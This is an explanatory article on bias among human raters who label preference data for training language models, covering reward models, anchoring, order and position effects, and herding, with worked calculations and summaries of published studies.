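# Rater bias in human feedback for AI training: anchoring, groupthink and blind evaluation

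## How human ratings train AI systems, and why raters should judge separately

Developers train and test AI systems partly with human judgement. They show people two or more answers that a language model has written to the same request and ask which is better or how good each one is. They then use these judgements to adjust the model or to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. The people who judge the answers are called raters (or annotators or labellers in the research literature), and many are contractors.

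Rater bias is the part of a rating that comes from something other than the answer. A score may shift because the rater has just read a terrible answer, can see colleagues' scores, or has seen a label proposed by a program. Much of the evidence on these shifts comes from crowdsourcing, online reviews, peer review and experiments on group decisions, and applying it to AI training requires some care.

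Errors that differ from rater to rater largely cancel out once enough people have rated, but adding more raters doesn't remove a bias that pushes them all the same way. The reason to have raters judge separately is that it makes them less likely to influence one another toward the same errors.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user gives a language model a prompt asking for a summary of a long forum post. The model writes two summaries, A and B, and a rater reads the post and both summaries, then picks A. This choice is called a preference comparison. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released almost 65,000 of these comparisons for Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Developers can also ask raters to score summaries on a scale, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that people often find comparisons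 easier and make them more reliably.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such picks to change a model's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out three stages. Developers first fine-tune a general language model on examples of good answers. Then they collect preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate that answer. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike its training data. Companies usually keep collecting comparisons and updating the reward model after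 the first round.

The middle stage needs a link between a number and a choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden quality, the reward r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula gives A a 50% chance of winning when the rewards are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Larger leads bring the probability closer to 100%. A's lead equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average reward of the human-written summaries.

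Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the rewards from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the algorithm uses the current rewards to compute the probability of the rater's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the rater picked A and the reward model scored A two points higher than B, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scored A two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty.

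The formula treats human inconsistency only as chance, so a rater's choice of the worse answer counts as the less likely outcome of a random draw. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap in the formula by a "rationality parameter", which represents how consistently people choose the better answer. Standard practice holds this parameter constant, which amounts to assuming uniform random noise and no systematic bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a related assumption, that preferences from different raters and contexts are interchangeable, so one label per pair is enough.

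### Why several ratings beat one

Collecting only one label per pair is common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most comparisons had only one contractor's label because of cost. But two contractors who judged the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random, so a second label would often have differed from the first.

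If five raters judge the same pair independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%. This is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable with every two voters added, and its reliability approaches certainty.

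Stiennon and colleagues measured the gain on real preference data. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label of three agreed 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right, three independent raters should have reached 81%, so the labellers fell short. But the researchers disagreed with one another about as often as the labellers did. If they also erred at the same rate as the labellers, and all comparisons were equally hard, independent errors would give about 78%, very close to the observed figure. The experiment therefore supports asking three people instead of one, but it doesn't show how independent their judgments were.

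Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Some comparisons have one, for example when summary B contains a plain falsehood. Others depend on taste or values, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that the average preference may then be the wrong target. They suggest that for text that affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group may deserve more weight. Calculations of rater error apply only to the part of a rating that the rater would take back on reflection, not to real differences of opinion, which a majority vote hides.

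### When errors go together

Now drop the assumption that errors are unrelated. Let each rater's score carry an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if it has no constant lean), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. It is 0 when one rater's error tells nothing about another's and 1 when they always err alike. Summing n errors produces n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

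variance of the average = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 this is the familiar σ²/n, which shrinks towards nothing as raters join. With any positive ρ it never falls below ρσ². That remainder is the shared error. Comparing the formula with σ²/n yields the effective number of raters, which is how many fully independent raters would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

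When the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.3, five raters provide about as much information as 2.3 independent raters, and a hundred provide about as much as 3.3. The limit is 1/ρ, or about 3.33, no matter how many raters are hired.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
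| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, models three voters answering questions, some of which mislead nearly everybody and others hardly anyone. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 73% at ρ = 0.3, and 70% at ρ = 1, where the extra two voters add nothing. In the same model, a majority of five raters is right about 74% of the time at ρ = 0.3, compared with 84% at ρ = 0. Even with an unlimited number of raters, accuracy at ρ = 0.3 reaches only about 77%, slightly worse than three independent raters.

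The best measurements of ρ in practice come from AI judges, language models that rate in place of people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The nine models together were worth 2.0 independent votes on a pairwise preference task and 2.2 to 2.5 on three tests of logical inference between sentences. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kind of inference test and still found only about two effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among AI judges of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 on three preference and rating datasets.

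People's errors seem less correlated, though the evidence is thinner. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the inference tests are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The illustrative value of 0.3 may therefore be too high for people who work separately. However, Kohli counted the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer, so this method cannot detect an error that most people share. The estimate also covers only inference questions, not human preferences between AI answers.

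### Anchoring

Anchoring, the pull of a value seen earlier on a later judgement, is a well-documented source of shared error. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic account in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

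Their explanation was that people start from the value in front of them and adjust it, but stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same numbers in ascending order. Their median guesses were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring as a habit found mainly in numerical prediction. Rating an AI answer from 1 to 7 is fairly similar to that task. Choosing between answers A and B is less similar, and the wheel experiment alone does not show that anchors affect such choices.

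A simple model captures the pull:

score = (1 − w) · own judgement + w · anchor + noise

The weight w ranges from 0 for a rater who ignores the anchor to 1 for a rater who copies it. In the wheel experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart, so w was about 20/55, or 0.36.

When many raters see the same anchor, averaging their scores reduces the noise and quirks in their individual judgements, but not the term w · anchor, which is identical in every score. For example, if raters would give an answer 4 out of 7 on average on their own, but they see a suggested score of 6 and w is 0.25, their average settles at 4.5. Increasing the number of raters from fifty to fifty thousand makes that average more precise but doesn't remove the half-point bias.

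Even an informative anchor can do this damage. Suppose the anchor is as accurate as a typical rater, its error is independent and varies from answer to answer, and w is 0.4 with no further noise. A lone rater benefits, because blending two independent opinions roughly halves the error variance, to 0.52σ². With four raters, the anchored and unanchored averages are equally accurate. With more than four, the anchor does harm. The average of a hundred separate judgements has an error variance of 0.01σ², compared with 0.16σ² for a hundred anchored ones. The correlation between the anchored raters' errors is 0.31, almost the value in the example above. This harm also matters when each comparison has a single label, because the reward model pools thousands of those labels and so acts as a kind of average itself.

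The effective number of raters doesn't account for an anchor that shifts every rating by the same amount. If every rater adds half a point to every answer, the correlation between their errors, ρ, may be zero even though the average is half a point too high. Li and colleagues note that their own correlation measure likewise detects shared fluctuation but not constant bias.

### What a rater may see too early

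People who rate AI answers can encounter four kinds of influence before they make up their minds, and some of these are shared by more raters than others.

The other answers a rater sees may also affect a rating. A mediocre answer, for example, may look better after a dreadful one. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked several answers side by side, so they saw every answer alongside others. If each rater gets a different random order, each answer appears next to different ones and much of the resulting error cancels across raters, whereas raters who all work through the same list in the same order share the error.

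When raters see other people's ratings, one rater's error can pass directly to the next. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop adding what they know themselves, so many matching scores may reflect only two or three independent judgements. This can happen even if raters don't see each other's scores. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers a shared chat room where they could discuss difficult comparisons. That probably helped them understand the task, but it also let them influence each other's judgements, which are analysed as if they were independent.

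Software may fill in a suggested label for the rater to confirm or correct. Everyone who judges the item then sees the same suggestion, so it is a common anchor in the sense used in the model above.

Raters who know which company or model version wrote an answer may let that knowledge affect their ratings. The resulting error recurs across prompts, so neither more prompts nor more raters will average it out. In a test of a new model against an old one, it directly skews the result.

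Hiding all four does not make raters independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent whenever voters cannot influence one another. Secret ballots leave common causes in place, such as the same misleading evidence or the same habits of thought. For raters, these would include the instruction sheet and a fluent, confident, false answer that fools each of them in private. Separate judging is still worthwhile because it removes the influences introduced by the rating procedure itself, which the developer controls and can change.

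Whether raters judge separately also affects how to read their agreement rate, which developers usually report as a sign of quality. When Stiennon and colleagues' researchers compared summaries on their own, they agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on difficulty. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. The discussion may have uncovered real mistakes, or some researchers may have given way, and either would raise the agreement rate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, could tell the difference because they asked 144 students factual questions with known answers. Students who saw the others' estimates moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group's overall error did not fall significantly. Raters who judge separately can also agree on wrong answers. Kohli's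 AI judges, which never saw each other's votes, were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 inference questions and wrong on 9% of those, whereas equally skilled judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Having the same raters test the finished model does not help. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, calls that practice "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has learned to please those raters, not whether their ratings capture what matters. Raters who share an influence tend to agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

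## How earlier items and earlier scores pull a rater's later scores

Even when raters can't see anyone else's scores, the answers they have already read can affect how they score later ones. The first few answers can set the scale for the whole batch, and the previous answer can pull the next score up or down. There is fairly good evidence that neighbouring items affect scores. Raters may also stick to a score after learning that they based it on a mistake, but a careful randomised trial found no sign of this. Most of this research concerns search results, translations, tweets and product reviews, so it applies to preference data for AI only by analogy.

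### The first items set the scale

When raters begin a batch, they don't yet know how good or bad the items will get, so they judge later ones against the few they have seen. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) showed this in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, where annotators read customer reviews of food products one at a time and scored the sentiment of each from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). They found a contrast effect: overall scores were lower when the most positive reviews came first and higher when the most negative came first. Over a run of fifteen reviews, annotators' average error was 19% larger on the first five than on the last five, and it had not levelled off by the end.

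A developer can also set the scale on purpose by showing raters a reference answer. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested this on machine-written text. The experiment is one of the closest to AI training, although its chatbots were primitive by today's standards. In it, 77 crowd workers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw the reply from the original human conversation, marked as worth 100. With that reference on screen, the average rating rose from 58.9 to 72.9 when workers rated both qualities together, and from 61.3 to 69.0 when they rated them on separate screens. In the weighted anchoring model, these shifts correspond to w values of about 0.34 and 0.20.

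Some of the rise may not be bias. On an open-ended scale, nobody knows what a 60 means until someone defines a unit, and a reference worth 100 does that. The workers also saw the number and the text together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reference also raised agreement among the workers in three of four comparisons, in one case from 0.15 to 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. That should worry a developer, because the workers may just have relied on the same number.

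### The pull of the previous item

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, isolated the effect of a single preceding item. They took 400 Bing queries and picked three documents for each, two as anchors and one as the target. They divided 220 professional assessors into three groups. One group judged only the targets, while the other two each judged one of the anchors and then the same target. Assessors rated documents Bad, Good or Perfect, and the majority of three assessors decided each label.

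After a Good or Perfect document, assessors tended to give the target the same label (assimilation). After a Bad document, they were less likely to call the target Bad (contrast). The shift was clearest after a Good document, with a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far two sets of labels differ) of 80.5, compared with 8.9 after Bad and 6.8 after Perfect. The published p-values for the two smaller shifts, 0.0028 and 0.0093, appear too low, because they match a test with one degree of freedom, whereas three labels give two. The correct values would be about 0.012 and 0.034, so the evidence for contrast after a Bad document is weaker than published.

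An earlier experiment by Scholer and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Assessors who started with many highly relevant documents gave lower labels to the ones that followed. Shokouhi and colleagues think both results can be true because a long run of good documents raises a rater's standard, while one good document hardly changes it but makes the rater expect the next to be similar.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the same pull in existing crowdsourced datasets. They fitted a simple equation:

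current label = β0 + β1 · previous label + β2 · true quality + noise

If workers judge each item on its merits, β1 is zero. A positive β1 means assimilation, and a negative one means either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who just answered "true" feels that a "false" is due.

In tasks with two possible answers, β1, the coefficient on a worker's previous answer, was negative. It was −0.57 among reasonably accurate workers judging which of two events happened first. The odds of a given answer were about 43% lower if the worker had just given it, so a probability of 50% would fall to 36%. The effect was smaller (−0.17) when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. For emotion scores on news headlines, β1 was close to zero among the better workers.

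Scores for machine translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers rated how much of the meaning a translation kept on a 100-point slider, and a higher score for one translation tended to be followed by a higher score for the next. β1 was 0.030 for reliable workers and 0.192 for those whose work failed quality checks. For reliable workers, it fell with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last.

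It's hard to find a rule that predicts the direction of the effect. Yes-or-no tasks produced contrast and the translation slider produced assimilation, but Toker and colleagues found contrast on a five-point scale. A developer therefore can't take a standard correction from these studies and would have to measure the effect on their own task.

### Why a fixed order is worse than a random one

Although β1 was only 0.030, using more workers did not remove the bias from the translation dataset. At least fifteen workers rated each batch, and all of them saw it in the same order, which was normal practice in crowdsourcing. Mathur and colleagues compared translations that came after a good one with translations that came after a bad one. The gap in scores was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation, 0.14 with five, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen.

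That gap is larger than the difference of about 0.07 that a β1 of 0.030 would produce, probably because Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations and used the workers' average as the true quality. Every worker saw the translations in the same order, so that average already included the part of the pull that workers shared, and β1 measured only the rest.

The anchoring model shows why extra raters help so little. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 7, the previous answer's score is the anchor, and its weight w is 0.1. If everyone reads this answer straight after one that deserves 1, each rater gives it 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 on average. Going from fifteen raters to fifteen hundred doesn't change that average. Another answer that deserves only 3.8 but always follows a 7 gets 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.1, so the worse answer gets the higher score.

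Now give each rater a separate random order. If the answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, the anchor is 4 on average and varies with a standard deviation of 2. For one rater, the pull is then a random error of about 0.2 points. Averaged over fifteen raters it shrinks to about 0.05, compared with a constant 0.3 under the fixed order. The scores still bunch slightly towards the middle, because an answer that deserves 6 averages 5.8. But this happens to every answer according to the same formula, so their ranking stays the same. (For a contrast effect, w is negative and the scores spread out instead.)

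Mathur and colleagues didn't expect a fixed order to change which translation system came out best overall, because each system's outputs were scattered at random through the batches. But they warned against using the scores of individual translations to train automatic metrics, because those scores were still biased. The warning seems to apply to reward models too, since they also learn from judgements of individual answers. Someone could exploit the bias by arranging a batch so that a favoured system's output always follows a good one.

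An item's position in the batch also affects its rating, whatever the neighbouring items are. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed 3,000 tweets that 908 people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language in batches of 50. The share of positive labels fell steadily through the batch, although it should have stayed level because the tweets were in random order. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

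Beck and colleagues lean towards tiredness or boredom as the explanation, but they couldn't test it because all fifteen people who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same order. They tried five layouts of the task with two labels each, and the decline was statistically significant in only five of those ten cases. Shuffling the tweets for each person would spread the decline evenly across the tweets, but it wouldn't raise the overall rate.

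### Left and right in preference comparisons

The answers within a single preference comparison also have an order, because one appears first or on the left. There are few measurements of how this order affects human raters, and most take up only a line or two in a paper on another topic.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released human comparisons that NVIDIA collected to train reward models. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, so the second won about 53% of the decided cases. The remaining tasks averaged out to no preference. Nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two came from tasks where the winner was only "slightly better", as one would expect if position mostly affects close calls. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the raters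 were right to prefer them.

*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of role-playing by language models, reports a similar lean, with 43.6% of human votes for option B and 39.2% for option A. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes data in which the positions were random. This is a cleaner test because randomising makes the two sides equally good on average, and people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. On the same data, three AI judges all leaned towards the second response, and one chose it more than 60% of the time. Position bias seems to be a much bigger problem for AI judges than for people.

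The interface can make this bias worse for people too. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one, and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. Because the top one is easier to accept, the developers randomised the order. Even so, a programmer in a hurry may accept the top completion without reading the other. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses only cases where the programmer accepted the bottom completion, which at least suggests that they had looked at both.

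Developers can also estimate the lean and remove it. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected more than 18,000 human judgements about where to place advertisements in AI answers, in random order, and added a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out ties, their version amounts to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + δ)))

Here δ is the advantage that answer A gets from appearing first, measured in the same units as the rewards. It is negative if raters favour the second position. If position caused all of the lean in the NVIDIA data, δ would be about −0.13, and for *SocialArena* it would be about −0.11. These effects are small next to a one-point difference in reward, but they can change the result when two answers are nearly equal. The method works only if the sides vary, because no formula can separate the quality of the new model's answers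 from their position if they always appear on the right.

When several people judge the same pair, it also matters that each gets a separate random order. If the developer shuffles the two answers once and shows everyone the same layout, the raters share any bias the order causes, as Mathur's workers did. None of these works measures whether one comparison affects the next, though the studies of tweets and translations give reason to look for that effect.

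### Do raters cling to their own first score?

The classic account of anchoring predicts that people who have already given a score will adjust it too little when they learn something new. Reviewers at computer science conferences seem to fit this pattern, as most keep their scores after the authors reply. At one large machine learning conference in 2016, scores changed in fewer than 10% of reviews after the reply. Anchoring may explain this, but the replies may also have been unconvincing.

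Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart and asked 108 researchers to review it. Half saw the working animation, which showed a large improvement. The other half saw only its first frame, which showed a tiny one. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter feigned surprise that they hadn't seen an animation, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews. Because the fault appeared to be technical, they had no reason to mark the paper down for it. If they anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the reviewers who saw the working animation from the start.

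| Average score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores closely matched the control group's. Liu and colleagues measured the difference with a statistic called A, the chance that a random control score is higher than a random revised score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. A was 0.50 for the overall score (p = 0.61) and 0.49 for strength of evidence. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, but the group's average still ended up close to the control group's, so a low revision rate doesn't prove that reviewers are anchoring.

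The result for the overall score is weaker than it sounds, because the frozen chart had lowered that score by only half a point. A was 0.59 before any revision, and the 95% confidence interval after revision runs from 0.40 to 0.61, so the data are compatible with anything from full adjustment to hardly any. In the anchoring model, the averages give a w of about 0.25, similar to the values from the chatbot experiment, but with a very large margin of error. The strength-of-evidence score is more informative. A started at 0.64, and the interval after revision, 0.38 to 0.59, excludes that value. Reviewers clearly adjusted their scores on the point that the correction addressed, although a modest pull could have gone undetected. Scores also varied more than Liu and colleagues had planned for, which reduced the trial's power to detect such a pull.

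The trial differs from ordinary rating work because its participants were researchers judging a paper in roughly their own field, and most felt fairly confident. Among the 26 who didn't, the 13 who revised their scores averaged 5.62, and the 13 in the control group averaged 6.15. This hints that unsure raters do anchor, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The reviewers also received an unmistakable correction and a request to act on it. A rater who realises at item 40 that the early scores were too generous gets no such prompt, and the software that Toker and colleagues built didn't let annotators go back.

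Most importantly, each reviewer judged only one paper, so the trial couldn't test whether one item affects the score of another. It tested whether people stay anchored to their own first score for an item when the facts about that item change. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the results on search documents and translations.

### Reducing sequence bias

The obvious first step is to give each rater a separate random order, which takes almost no effort. Mathur and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both recommend random ordering, though neither group ran an experiment to measure the gain. Random ordering can make the data look worse by increasing disagreement between raters. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes giving each annotator a different random order of texts to score for subjectivity. One annotator noticed that a text seemed more objective when it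 followed several highly subjective ones. The paper suggests that these differences in context may account for some of the disagreement between annotators. A fixed order might have hidden that disagreement by skewing everyone's scores in the same way.

Random order doesn't help raters who are still learning the task, but a calibration batch might. This is a few items that raters score before the real work starts and that the developer then discards. Toker and colleagues tested the idea as part of 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, using machine learning to find which opening reviews led to accurate scores later. Their rules were to start with a moderate review, then show a very negative one, then one near the middle of the scale. The last two should be reviews on which people largely agree.

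With three such reviews at the start, annotators' average error on the next fifteen fell from 0.58 to 0.47 points. Three random reviews lowered it only to 0.54, so most of the gain came from choosing the reviews well. The same rules cut the error by 23% on a second set of food reviews and by 24% on hotel reviews. These figures exclude the unavoidable error from using whole-number scores when the correct answer is an average such as 3.4. With that error included, the reductions for the three sets are about 14%, 14% and 11%.

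Calibration may help less in long batches, since the pull that Mathur and colleagues measured had faded by about two-thirds towards the end of 100 items without it. A calibration batch also gives every rater the same anchor. Toker and colleagues measured how far individual annotators were from the correct score, not how far off their average was, so it isn't clear how much shared error remains. Rotating several calibration sets would be a sensible precaution.

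Developers can also choose the order of items deliberately or correct the scores afterwards. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) tried both in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*. In an online experiment, crowd workers read product reviews and said whether the product interested them. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement with the correct answers by 3 percentage points over a random order. A system that estimated how anchored each worker was and chose the next review accordingly raised it by 7 points. However, the "correct answer" was whether the original reviewer had liked the product, which can differ from whether the worker was interested in it.

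To correct decisions afterwards, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a classifier that judged each item without knowing its position in the sequence. The longer a person had gone without accepting anything, the more likely the method was to treat a rejection as anchored and let the classifier overturn it. This raised agreement by 5 points for products and by 2 points for 26,174 real decisions on applicants to a graduate programme. It's doubtful how much of this gain comes from removing anchoring. In the admissions data, the classifier matched the final decisions 98–99% of the time and the human reviewers 84–90%, so any rule that gave the classifier's judgments more weight would have raised agreement. The published rule can also only turn rejections into acceptances, yet the reported gains for products include more correct rejections.

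Both methods would be awkward to use on preference data. Alternating strong and weak answers requires knowing which are which before anyone has rated them. A developer could use an existing reward model to guess, but its mistakes would affect the order in which people see the answers. Letting a classifier overturn labels would interfere more, because it mixes a machine's judgement into data that is supposed to record what people prefer.

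## What happens when raters see other people's ratings

Raters who can see their colleagues' choices have more information and often choose better because of it, but the group's verdict can still get worse. When people vote one after another and can see the running count, a couple of early mistakes may decide the result, and later votes add little information. Experiments with quiz questions and online ratings support this fairly well. One experiment tested labelling work directly, using search results, but it applies to preference data for AI only by analogy.

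### Two reasons for following other people

People follow others partly because the others may know something they don't. A rater who sees that three colleagues preferred answer A may suspect that they noticed a mistake in answer B. Psychologists call this informational influence. People also follow others to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing, which is called normative influence. For example, a new contractor may hesitate to overrule a supervisor's label even when it looks wrong.

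Solomon Asch gave the best-known demonstration of normative influence in the 1950s. He seated a student among helpers who posed as fellow subjects, and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. When the helpers all gave the same wrong answer, the students went along with it about a third of the time. *Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that some students later admitted they had knowingly given wrong answers so as not to "foul up" the results or anger the others. Other students had begun to doubt their own eyes, so even this experiment mixes the two kinds of influence.

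Anonymity reduces the social pressure to agree, but raters can still treat other people's ratings as evidence of the right answer, which is called informational influence. In an estimation experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students sat in separate cubicles, had no contact with one another and earned money only for accuracy. Their estimates still converged once they could see each other's numbers. A developer who hides raters' names but shows their scores therefore removes only some of the influence raters have on each other.

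### How a cascade starts

Informational influence can mislead a group even when everyone in it reasons well. Suppose raters choose one after another between answers A and B, and A is better. Each rater's private judgement is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Raters see all earlier choices but not the reasons for them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own judgement.

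The first rater has only their private judgement to go on. The second rater also follows their own judgement. If it matches the first rater's choice, there is no conflict. If it doesn't, the two cancel out, and the rule for ties is that raters follow their own judgement. The first two choices therefore show what each rater privately thought.

Now suppose the first two raters both chose B, and the third privately prefers A. That is one judgement against two equally reliable ones, so the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of B, which makes it the sensible choice. The fourth rater can work out that the third would have chosen B either way, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth rater and everyone who follows are therefore in the same position as the third, so even a count of 100 to 0 would rest on only two judgements.

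If the first two raters disagree, their choices cancel out and the third rater starts afresh. Both raters in a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. They split in the remaining 42% of cases, which only postpones the cascade. The chance that it eventually starts on the wrong answer is

P(wrong cascade) = 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

A long run of visible ratings is right about 84.5% of the time, barely better than the 84% for a majority of five blind raters. A majority of 101 blind raters would be right more than 99.99% of the time. A cascade starts after 3.4 raters on average, and later ratings add no information. A developer could get the same 84.5% by collecting blind ratings until one answer leads by two.

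Harder comparisons do worse. If private judgements are right only 60% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 31%.

Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published the first models of this kind in 1992. The models assume that people weigh the evidence correctly, but real people tend to trust their own opinion too much, which helps protect the group from wrong cascades. If raters abandon their own judgement only when one answer leads by three, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 7.3%, and the run is about as reliable as eleven blind raters. A rater who goes against a lead of two will be wrong 70% of the time, but that rating gives later raters some real information.

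### Planted votes and lucky first ratings

Herding is hard to detect in ordinary ratings because a good item will receive high scores both early and late, even if no rater is influenced by the others. Researchers have to change the early ratings or find cases where those ratings were changed by chance.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) planted votes on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 95,290 of these were untouched controls, so about 6,000 received a planted vote. A single early upvote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. The whole increase was error, because the researchers chose the comments at random and the upvote was therefore unrelated to quality.

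A planted downvote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers copied the downvote and others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Taylor also reports that both kinds of planted vote drew more votes, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted unusually positive or negative voters. The share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. For paid raters, changes of opinion are more relevant than changes in who votes, because paid raters have to rate whatever they receive.

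Product ratings show a similar effect. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, compared ratings of the same beers on two websites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. They examined beers whose first rating was in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating. Among beers with at least 20 ratings, the long-term averages still differed by 0.28 standard deviations.

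This is weaker evidence than a planted vote. The comparison uses the same beer on both sites, but their users may have different tastes, which would push the first rating and all later ones in the same direction. Lederrey and West checked whether first ratings for particular styles or countries were systematically higher on one site. The balance was good for the common categories, but the group with the most extreme differences had only about 250 beers, too few for a close check. The long-term averages also seem to include the first rating, which would explain a little of the remaining gap.

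Experts can also change their ratings when they see other people's. Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty members to review 47 research proposals. After submitting their scores, most reviewers saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented this range and placed all of it either above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews, nearly always by one point and towards the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers could revise but saw no other scores, nobody changed their score.

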